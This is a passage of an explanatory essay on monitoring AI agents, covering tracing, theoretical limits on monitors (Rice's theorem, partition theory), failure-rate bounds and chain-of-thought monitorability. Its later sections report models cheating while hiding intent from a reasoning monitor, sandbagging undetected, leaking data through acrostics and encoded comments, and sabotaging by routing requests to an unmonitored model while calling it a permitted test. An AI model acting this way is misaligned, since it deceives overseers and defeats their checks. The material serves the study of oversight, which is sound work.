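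Moshkovich and Zeltyn suggest combining random sampling, fuller recording when something unusual happens, and selective rules about what to keep. For example, the bank could keep full records of every refusal and 1% of acceptances. That would preserve the evidence in this case, but would usually lose the evidence when the agent accepted a fraudster. Recording more when something looks unusual would not have helped, because every reading from the woman's application was normal. Full recording costs so little that the bank has no good reason to sample.

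### How many operators monitor their agents

The best recent figures on the use of monitoring come from New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software. Its 2026 survey, produced with Enterprise Technology Research, covered 2,575 IT and engineering staff worldwide (Young, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*). Under30CEO, a business site, reports the results of the financial services edition, which covered 278 of those respondents. Monitoring of agentic systems stood at 38% in finance and 44% in the wider group, and 22% of financial firms ran agents with no monitoring at all. Respondents expected monitoring of agentic systems to reach 75% in finance and 77% in the wider group within a year.

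New Relic benefits if companies believe they are behind, so these figures warrant some caution. They also don't measure how good the monitoring is. A firm that checks only whether its agents are running could reasonably say that it monitors them. A survey by Elastic, another vendor, suggests that thorough coverage is much rarer. It found that 85% of organisations planned to monitor their language-model applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up.

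How quickly coverage is growing is unclear. New Relic's *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025) reports that use of AI monitoring rose from 42% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. The 2026 survey gives 47% for AI applications, but the question may have been different, so the lower number does not establish a decline. The 77% forecast reflects what respondents hoped to do, and such plans are often delayed. Still, if fewer than half of operators have installed tools that already exist, a large part of today's gap is temporary.

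### Complete records of wrong decisions

The tooling argument is weaker when an operator has a complete record and still has to decide whether the agent acted correctly. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reschedules medical appointments. The patient asks it to keep the old appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, even though every tool call succeeds. In another example, an expense agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and the trace looks normal from receipt to payment.

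Better tools can catch the first mistake fairly easily. Once someone writes down that confirmation must come before cancellation, a program can check the order of the calls in every trace. The sightseeing tour is harder to judge because some conferences include tours. A checker needs to know the company's policy and something about the event, and the trace may contain neither. The backdoor that AgentSpy missed posed a similar problem, because whether the change was harmful depended on what the task required.

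The refused applicant could be an even harder case. If the news article gives the woman's age, the officer can see that the agent has the wrong person. If it gives only a name, even a perfect record of both agents won't show whether she is the applicant, and the bank will have to look elsewhere for more information about the applicant.

### Errors that appear many steps later

Even when the outcome is plainly wrong, the cause may be many steps earlier in the trace. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that reads an outdated entry from its memory at step 3 and fails at step 18. They note that OpenTelemetry spans don't record how fresh a memory is or which pieces of information a decision relied on. Adding a date to each memory entry would be easy. Recording what a decision relied on is much harder, because the order of events in a trace doesn't establish that one caused another.

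To investigate, the bank could save the agent's state just before the final model call, delete the words "adverse coverage found", and run the call again. One repeat would prove little, since the same input can produce different answers. But if the agent refused in 18 of 20 repeats with the words and in one of 20 without them, the bank would have good evidence that the words caused the refusal. Wang and colleagues recommend saving such checkpoints, mainly so that operators can return an agent to a point before it went wrong.

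The researchers also tested whether a program could find early errors. They ran 32 small tasks, such as refunds and configuration changes, three times each, and deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions in 72 of the 96 runs. A monitor with the complete trace identified all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms, and a further step found the exact decision that caused each fault. This is an impressive result for recording, but the tasks were short and the researchers had planted every fault. Unplanned mistakes in long traces are likely to be harder to find.

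The same experiment measured what happened when the system tried to repair the faults. Each row below adds a step to the one above it.

| Type of intervention | Correct final result | No unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after a failed run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Interruption during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Interruption with the cause identified | 100.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

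Repairing faults after the run fixed almost every final result but did nothing for safety, because the agent had still taken the unsafe action, such as changing the wrong customer's order. Interrupting the agent during the run prevented most of the harm. The remaining failures happened when an agent took an irreversible step before the monitor's next check.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues on similar grounds that logging a failure gives insight without restoring correctness or safety. This is a sound objection to relying on records for control, but it doesn't show that the operator cannot know what happened. A bank that reads the trace a day later has closed its observability gap for that run. It can then withdraw a mistaken refusal, though it may not be able to recover a mistaken payment.

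### What counts as one observation

Engineers have not settled what to observe in an agent. Steinder and Franke say that a single model call is too small a unit and that a full trace is expensive. A third option is to study how an agent's behaviour varies over many runs of the same task, but operators rarely have that many runs in production.

Some faults can't be seen in any single trace. If repeated runs disagree as often as McKinsey's figures suggest, the bank can have a complete, plausible record of a refusal even though another run would have resulted in approval.

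Bühler and colleagues can measure part of this variation with AgentSpy, which calculates what share of a run's activity involved each command, file and server. To compare two runs, it adds up the smaller of the two shares for each item, then divides by the sum of the larger shares. The score ranges from 0 for runs with nothing in common to 1 for runs with identical shares. For example, if one run divides its server connections equally between the company register and a news site, and another divides them 75% to 25%, the score is (0.50 + 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.50), or 0.6.

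For one of the models they tested, repeated runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.30 for groups that included a different task. Agents therefore vary a good deal even when the task stays the same. A low score isn't necessarily bad, because there may be several good ways to do a job. Two runs with the same activity can also end in different decisions.

The bank could measure its agent's consistency directly by rerunning 30 of each day's applications ten times, with the letters switched off. That would add 300 runs to the usual 3,000, or about 10% to the cost of running the model. The bank could then estimate how often decisions depend on chance, but it could identify the affected applicants only among the 30 it had selected.

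## What theory says no monitor can detect

Even if the bank keeps every record and reruns a sample of applications each day, someone has to work out which runs went wrong. Staff can't read 3,000 traces a day, so the bank would want a program to do it. Several papers argue that no program can do this perfectly, however good the records are. They give three separate reasons: some rules are too hard for any algorithm to apply, some situations look identical to the monitor, and some failures are too rare to show up in tests. A reply to one usually doesn't answer the other two.

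### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten will finish, while one that searches for an even prime number above 2 never will. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell the two apart in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called Halts, which correctly answers "finishes" or "runs forever" for any program and any input. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Halts to predict what that program does when given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if Halts answers "finishes" and finishing if Halts answers "runs forever". When we give Contrary its own code, either answer from Halts is wrong, so Halts can't exist.

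A question is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer. The halting problem is undecidable, because no program does this.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that this difficulty extends to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can always tell whether another will ever delete a customer's file, although it can easily check whether the other is longer than 100 lines.

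For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation, where it can't touch any files, and then deletes a customer's file if M finishes. The new program deletes a file exactly when M finishes, so anyone who could always predict the deletion could also tell whether M finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report from November 2026, Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long give a version of Rice's theorem that concerns the actions a program performs rather than its final result. They also prove that harm and safety are not symmetrical. An engineer can confirm that a program will eventually delete a file by running it until it does, but can't confirm that it never will this way, because the deletion could always come at the next step.

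### The case against governing agents by their behaviour

In *The Two Boundaries*, Alan McCann of the company Mashin uses Rice's theorem to argue that companies cannot fully govern AI agents by judging their behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. Companies write agents in general-purpose languages such as Python, in which a program can carry out any computation.
2. A policy that permits some actions and forbids others concerns what the agent's program does, not how someone wrote it.
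3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it complies with such a policy.
4. Any filter or monitor that judges behaviour will therefore miss some violations, stop some permitted actions, or both.

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect verdict on every possible program, but it is much less informative about a single system. It doesn't show how often the bank's monitor will be wrong, or whether the bank's agent is one of the hard cases. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann acknowledges that the results on verification describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

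In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a similar result about corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions for corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program halts.

### When an exact monitor exists

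A monitor that observes a running agent has an advantage over a program that reads the agent's code, because it doesn't have to predict anything. Amer, Kinczel and Long work out when such a monitor can be perfect.

Each run of a program is modeled as a sequence of actions, such as system calls or commands to a device. The policy is a set of forbidden sequences, and once a sequence is forbidden, so is every longer sequence that begins with it. Before each action, the monitor examines the actions so far and the one about to happen, and either stops the program or lets it continue. An exact monitor stops every forbidden sequence at the step where it becomes forbidden and never stops a permitted one.

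They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that some program can always tell forbidden sequences from permitted ones. If such a program exists, the monitor can run it before every action. Conversely, if we have an exact monitor, we can use it to check any sequence by feeding it one action at a time. The sequence is forbidden if the monitor stops us and permitted if we reach the end. The monitor is therefore such a program itself, so if no such program exists, no exact monitor exists either.

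When the set of forbidden sequences is undecidable, a monitor that stops all of them must also stop infinitely many permitted ones, and a monitor that never stops a permitted sequence must let infinitely many forbidden ones through. If it made only finitely many mistakes, an engineer could list them as exceptions and make the monitor exact, which is impossible for an undecidable set. Randomness doesn't help either. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that, for an undecidable policy on a model that can produce any text, every randomised text filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

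Better engineering will not remove this limit. The report is a preprint, but its proofs are short and build on established theorems.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce exactly

Many rules that operators care about are decidable. The table applies the theorem to some rules the bank might set for its agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay out more than $10,000 | Yes | The monitor can compare each payment with the limit |
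| Never send a letter before the passport check | Yes | The monitor can check the order of the actions |
| Never write a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | The monitor can search the text |
| Never hand over a script that would delete customer files | Not in general | The answer depends on what the script would do when it runs |
| Never refuse an applicant because of someone else's record | The theorem doesn't say | Nobody has defined the rule as a set of action sequences |

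Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine from an agent's code whether the agent will ever make a payment of more than $10,000. A monitor can still enforce that limit by checking each payment just before the agent makes it and blocking any that are too large. This requires someone to specify the forbidden actions in advance, and the monitor must be able to observe and stop every action. These conditions don't always hold in practice. The bank's monitor cannot observe what happens on another company's servers, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some agents took irreversible steps before the monitor's next check.

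The script is harder to catch because writing a file is usually harmless, and the damage depends on the file's contents. A monitor would have to determine from the text what the script would do before the agent handed it over, so Rice's theorem applies again. But if another monitor observes the script when it runs, that monitor can stop the deletion. The backdoor that AgentSpy missed is similar, since AgentSpy would probably have raised an alert if the agent had later sent code to the attacker's server.

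McCann proposes a design in which the agent's code can only produce structured requests, such as a request to send an email, and cannot carry them out itself. A single gate checks that the agent has permission before carrying out each request. The gate never has to analyse the program that made the request.

McCann also claims that no runtime monitor can determine whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy, unless someone restricts the class of programs. That is too strong for actions named in advance. The payment monitor works with any program, as long as every payment passes through it. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since McCann calls a monitor that can block actions a "governance boundary". McCann concedes that such a boundary would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one, and that most existing agent systems would need a new architecture to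 use it.

A gate would not have helped the refused applicant, because the agent had permission to send the letter it sent. The same sequence of actions would have been correct if the news story had been about her.

### Finite tasks

Turing's proof relies on programs that can run forever, while the bank's agent stops after perhaps 20 steps. This limit matters because, according to a result by Nayebi, a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether an agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps.

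Operators should be careful about relying on that result. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within the chosen number of steps is exactly zero, but running the agent many times can only show that violations are probably rare. The check also doesn't cover what the agent does after those steps.

Amer, Kinczel and Long make a related point about text filters. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an exact filter exists as a list of verdicts, one for each possible output. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce this list for every maximum length.

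Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long. If the bank's agent can choose among 1,000 tool calls at each step, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 20 calls, which is too many to check in advance. A monitor has to check only the sequence that happens. Großmann's paper notes, for instance, that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on large networks in the worst case.

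Filters can face the same problem. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. When tasks are finite, the limit is therefore often one of scale rather than principle, and it may be mild for one system and prohibitive for another.

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make alignment decidable by building AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects this reliance on finite tasks in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system, though perhaps too slowly to be practical. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every rule, whether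 all finite systems obey it.

If a system can rewrite itself, each rewrite produces a new finite system to check. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can keep its safety certificate automatically.

The bank's agent doesn't rewrite its own model. The developer and the bank change the system in separate releases, and the bank can check each release before using it. Checking takes time and money, but Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem would matter more for a system that changed itself faster than anyone could check it.

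Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would be just as hard to verify. This objection is reasonable for a supervisor that has to judge everything the first system might do, but a program that blocks large payments needs no general intelligence, and engineers can verify it separately. They have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating-system kernel.

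### Cautious monitors

The exact-monitor theorem counts sequences, so it doesn't measure how often errors happen. A monitor can be wrong about infinitely many sequences that no agent ever produces.

More encouragingly, Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a text filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The filter allows only a finite list of permitted outputs, long enough to cover almost everything the model produces in practice. Someone still has to decide which outputs belong on the list, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that in every case.

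The bank could do something similar by letting its agent send only a few approved letters and passing all other cases to staff. This would guarantee the wording of the agent's letters but take more staff time. The theorem doesn't determine the right balance between the two.

A cautious monitor can also cause harm. Amer, Kinczel and Long warn that blocking a permitted output may withhold important information, such as a warning or a remedy. In the bank's case, a monitor that rejected every applicant with adverse news coverage would have refused the woman too.

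### Situations that look the same to a monitor

A monitor can't apply even a simple rule if it lacks the information the rule requires. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a single-author preprint, develops this idea into a theory of monitors and evaluators.

Mahran describes an observer by its partition, which groups together possible inputs that the observer can't tell apart. Any verdict, score or alarm that the observer computes from its readings must be the same for every input in a group. More computing power won't change this, just as it couldn't locate the second parked car in Kalman's test.

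The bank might receive any of four applications, a, b, c and d. The passport is genuine in a and b but forged in c and d. The news story is about the applicant in a and c but about someone else in b and d. A passport check can separate a and b from c and d, and a check on the story's subject can separate a and c from b and d.

| Monitors in use | Groups they can tell apart |
|---|---|
| One passport check | {a, b} and {c, d} |
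| Two passport checks | {a, b} and {c, d} |
| One story check | {a, c} and {b, d} |
| One passport check and one story check | {a}, {b}, {c} and {d} |

A second passport check that divides passports the same way as the first adds nothing, even if it comes from another vendor. Mahran proves that, in general, an additional monitor helps if and only if it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates.

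This rule assumes that monitors never make random errors. Real passport checks do, so a second check might catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it can't reveal a difference that neither check measures.

The refused applicant was in situation b. The bank's default readings would have been the same in situation a, where the story is about the applicant, so no alarm based on them could have detected the mistake. The limit is one of principle for those readings, but the bank can remove it by adding a different check, such as comparing the applicant's age with any age given in the article.

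In a related theorem, Mahran shows that an agent that controls one source of information, such as its own account of a task, can misrepresent only those differences that all the other sources miss. This holds only if the operator compares the sources and the agent cannot influence the others. The theorem supports AgentSight's approach of comparing an agent's messages with records from the operating system.

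### What tests can show about a missing ability

Developers often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and Mahran is more pessimistic about this. Suppose a model can make every distinction that some weaker model makes. It could then give exactly the same replies as the weaker model. If it does, no evaluator who looks only at behaviour, however perceptive, can tell the two apart.

Faking an ability is much harder than hiding one. A model that can't tell two questions apart has to give both the same reply, so if they need different answers, it will get at least one wrong. Tests can therefore show that a model can tell the questions apart, but they can't show that it is unable to unless the evaluator assumes that the model is answering as well as it can.

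In Mahran's example, a judge reads only the final digit of worked solutions, some with valid reasoning and some without. The judge can catch an examinee that misreads 8 as 3, because it will give the same reply to both digits and get one wrong. But the judge cannot tell an examinee that reads the reasoning from one that doesn't if both give the same digit. A second judge that reads the reasoning would let a cooperative examinee prove that it reads it too, but still couldn't distinguish an examinee that hides this ability from one that lacks it.

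Almost by definition, no monitor can tell exact copies apart, because identical replies give it identical evidence. How much this matters depends on whether a real model could produce such a copy. The theorem shows only that suitable replies exist, not that the model could work out what they are or would try to.

To imitate a particular weaker model, the stronger one would have to predict how that model's behavior looks to the evaluator. A mistake wouldn't necessarily reveal the imitation, because, as Mahran points out, unusual replies are evidence of concealment only if the evaluator already knows how an honest weak model would reply.

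The theory also assumes that models have no memory between tests, so the same input always produces the same reply. This is reasonable if every task starts afresh, because an evaluator can then treat the whole task as a single input. The assumption fails for agents that save notes from one task and use them in the next, and Mahran excludes such agents from the theory.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Mahran handles this by counting the random seed, the number that determines the choices, as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control the seed, a model that confuses two questions might pass both by luck. If it gives the right answer to the first question with probability p, it can give the right answer to the second with probability at most 1 − p. Its chance of passing both is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the evaluator asks each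 question five times, the chance of passing every time is at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

Another way around the theorem is to change the model. In an experiment Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues (2025) told models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and test, although noise normally makes a model worse. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the ability back.

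Researchers set up the concealment in these experiments, so it may have been easier to undo than concealment that arises another way. The results still show that Mahran's limit is weaker for someone who can alter the model. The bank can't add noise to weights that are on the developer's computers, so the limit it faces comes partly from its lack of access.

If Mahran is right, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) can't rely on behavioural tests alone to prove that a model lacks an ability. It would also have to give a reason to believe that the model wasn't hiding the ability.

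Partition theory explains less about ordinary mistakes. It explains why the bank's readings didn't reveal the agent's mistake, but not why the agent made it. Mahran counts any information a system can act on as perceived, including text it can merely copy. A language model that can copy its whole prompt therefore counts as distinguishing every possible prompt, however little it understands. The bank's agent could probably have quoted the news article word for word, but it still refused the wrong woman, which Mahran would call a failure of competence.

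### A million tasks without a failure

Suppose an operator's rules are decidable and it can recognise every failure. It checks 1,000,000 tasks and finds no failures.

If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

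p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000,000 tasks, p is about 3 in a million. If the true rate were higher than that, the operator would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But if the operator handles 10 million tasks a day, its record is compatible with about 30 failures a day.

| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures still possible at 3,000 tasks a day | Failures still possible at 10 million tasks a day |
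|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 9 a day | 30,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 every 11 days | 300 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 a year | 30 a day |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 every 9 years | 1 a day |

Multiplying the bound by the number of tasks gives about three, however many tasks there are, so even a year without failures can't rule out an average of three a year. No amount of sampling can prove that the rate is zero, which is a limit in principle. Sampling more tasks does lower the bound. A large operator collects 30 million tasks in three days, but someone or something has to check them all.

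The check also has to recognise failures. By the bank's default readings, the refused woman's application was a success. If a monitor catches only a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(s × n). With AgentSpy's detection rate of 78%, a bound of 3 in a million would rise to about 3.8 in a million. Even that is too optimistic, because all of AgentSpy's misses were of the backdoor, and a clean record would provide no bound on failures of that kind.

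The tasks must also be independent. If the million tasks were 10,000 different cases, each repeated 100 times with the same result, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. Software faults often affect many similar tasks at once, as Anthropic's caching bug did.

A bound also stops applying when conditions change. The million tasks come from one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools and a certain mix of users. Even a small change to the instructions can matter, as Anthropic found with its length limit for Claude Code. If the bank changed its agent's instructions every week, it would have at most 21,000 tasks from any one version, and its best possible bound would be about 1 in 7,000.

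Attackers can change the conditions on purpose. Amer, Kinczel and Long show how the expected loss from attacks can be large even if a filter makes few mistakes in ordinary use. If a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one application in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs the bank $50,000. The expected loss is then at least 50 cents per application, or $1,500 a day at 3,000 applications a day. A million ordinary applications without a failure would provide almost no evidence about this risk.

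McCann uses a similar calculation to argue that monitoring is inadequate for agents. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action has an independent 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 actions is unmonitored is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. For 1,000 actions, it is 99.996%.

The arithmetic is correct, but unmonitored actions don't occur at random; they depend on which tools the agent uses. An agent that uses only monitored tools will never take an unmonitored action, while an agent that needs an unmonitored tool for every task will take one on every task. An unmonitored action may also be harmless. McCann's figures are a good reason to find out which tools the monitor misses, but they don't measure the risk of harm.

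Operators can test for rare failures rather than wait for them to occur. Suppose the bank's agent makes mistakes only when an applicant shares a name with someone in the news, and one applicant in 1,000 does. A million ordinary applications would include only about 1,000 of these cases. If the bank instead tested 100,000 invented applications with shared names and found no failures, it could bound the failure rate in such cases at 3 in 100,000, or 3 in 100 million across all applicants. This works only if the bank thinks of shared names beforehand and the invented applications resemble real ones.

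## Reading the model's reasoning and internal states

Knowing how its agent reached each decision would help the bank catch faults that nobody thought to test for. The bank might learn this from the model's chain of thought or from its internal states.

In the refused applicant's case, the model might have written "the article names the same woman, so she has a history of fraud". A compliance officer could have checked the article and found the mistake in a minute. But the model might instead have written "several risk factors support a high rating" and left out the article.

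### Why a model may have to reason in text

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layers below it and passes its own results up. A high layer's results can reach the lower layers only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of an argument, which is a simplification of how real layers work. The model can take at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. An argument of 1,000 successive steps needs ten passes, so the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way.

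In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. They also expect this reasoning to be readable by default, because models learn from human writing to use words in their usual senses. Many of the paper's contributors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies whose models they discuss.

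They distinguish this need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so. A monitor can also use reasoning that a model writes out without needing to, but a model can lose that tendency more easily than the need. Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the internal states.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as planned sabotage, probably require extended reasoning. The bank's mistake did not require it, because a model can match two identical names in very few steps without needing to write anything about the match. The chain of thought may therefore be less reliable for detecting simple mistakes like this than for detecting an elaborate fraud.

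### Causes that the text leaves out

Researchers can test a chain of thought by changing something in the task and checking whether the text mentions the change. In a 2025 experiment cited by Korbak and colleagues, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, but in most of these cases the chain of thought did not mention the hint.

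The bank could copy this design to check whether the chain of thought leaves out causes of refusals, without trusting anything the model writes. It could run 100 applications as normal, then run them again with an added note that a colleague considers the applicant risky. If refusals rose from 10 to 40 and the chain of thought mentioned the note in only six of the 40, then the note caused about 30 refusals, and the chain of thought left it out in at least 24 of them.

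Another approach is to score the text itself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models' chains of thought received high ratings on difficult benchmarks.

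Good coverage is useful, but it doesn't establish what caused the answer. If the model refused an applicant because of the colleague's note and then wrote three respectable reasons for the refusal, the text could have full coverage and still be misleading. Emmons and colleagues say their scores measure default behaviour, and that developers should also test models that are trying to evade monitoring.

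### How training changes the text

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of text that led to rewarded answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. This is why, as Korbak and colleagues report, models that cheat often write phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating.

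Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), whose work Korbak and colleagues also cite, tried penalising such phrases while training a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. A second model read the chain of thought and reduced the reward if it found an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the first model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. A developer looking only at the second model's reports would have thought that cheating was declining.

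Developers can also create this pressure by accident. If they reward final answers that look good, the reasoning may start to look good too, because the same weights produce both. If they use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating, after several training runs they may be left with the kinds of cheating the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues add that a very large amount of reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English.

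Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested ways to do this on several models, each with several monitors. The overall score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and a second version of the score rose in 26. In one example, the trained models connected a misleading privacy promotion to an instruction to push for downloads, and acknowledged that the promotion was deceptive. But scores on some individual tasks fell substantially, so a bank would need results for its own kind of task.

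These experiments suggest that developers can make a language model's reasoning more or less readable, sometimes without meaning to.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its newest model's abilities and safety tests, OpenAI uses an evaluation suite that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. In each test, the model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the truth.

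Some tests use the hint design. Others check which method the model used on a problem that has only a few possible solutions, or whether it tried to cheat on a programming task.

The score, called g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

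OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that saw different parts of the record.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Chain of thought and actions | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly so. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

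The gap did not close on two tests. In one, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added information changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for each answer. Chen and colleagues had found the same problem using hints more than a year earlier.

In a test with impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described it as a way round the rules. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

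The improvement in the second row is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, OpenAI asked both models to secretly leak confidential figures while doing another task. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics and image captions. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, which the monitor noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the leak.

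### When a model evades the monitor

OpenAI also tested Astra in conditions that encouraged evasion. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy storage system, because it rarely did so unprompted, and looked only at the successful attacks. When they did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read Astra's chain of thought detected every attack. When they added a message that such a monitor was present, its detection rate fell substantially, although they had not told Astra to hide anything. Some of these attacks had no chain of thought. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still detected every attack.

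A related test measures how well a model can follow arbitrary instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it in alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

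The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. Control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning, as with earlier models.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, was harder to detect than the attack on the decoy. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on 400 questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

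A fuller record did not solve this problem. OpenAI gave the complete runs, without the instruction to sandbag, to the first stage of its production monitor. That monitor detected almost none of the sandbagging on the 400 questions, and on a programming benchmark it caught 2.1% of the cases in which Astra was trying to avoid detection. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model gave it by mistake or on purpose. Mahran's theorem left open whether a real model could hide an ability well enough to deceive an evaluator, and these results suggest that one now can on some tests.

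Sabotage leaves more evidence. OpenAI gave Astra a real programming task and a secret one, such as disabling a monitoring service. Monitors with access to the actions did much better than those limited to the chain of thought, and a specialised monitor with the full record missed very few successful attempts. In one attempt that it missed, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a narrow, permitted test.

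Tasks that require long reasoning were the hardest to hide. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly while programming. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that checked the full record for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. This result supports the argument from necessity. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought.

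*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, disputes that inference. A harmful task may require written reasoning without requiring *incriminating* reasoning. An agent stealing from the bank could openly work through payment schedules and exchange rates, which would look like part of its job. The secret mathematics was also easy to spot because the monitor was looking for it specifically. The objection is a good one, because the experiment shows only that Astra can't easily disguise reasoning that is out of place, which is a narrower result than OpenAI's conclusion.

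### How much a model can do without writing

The argument from necessity covers only tasks too hard for a model to do in its internal states, and that set is shrinking. AISI measured the length of competition mathematics problems by the time a person needs to solve them, and estimated the length at which a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for the next model, Astra, almost nine times as long.

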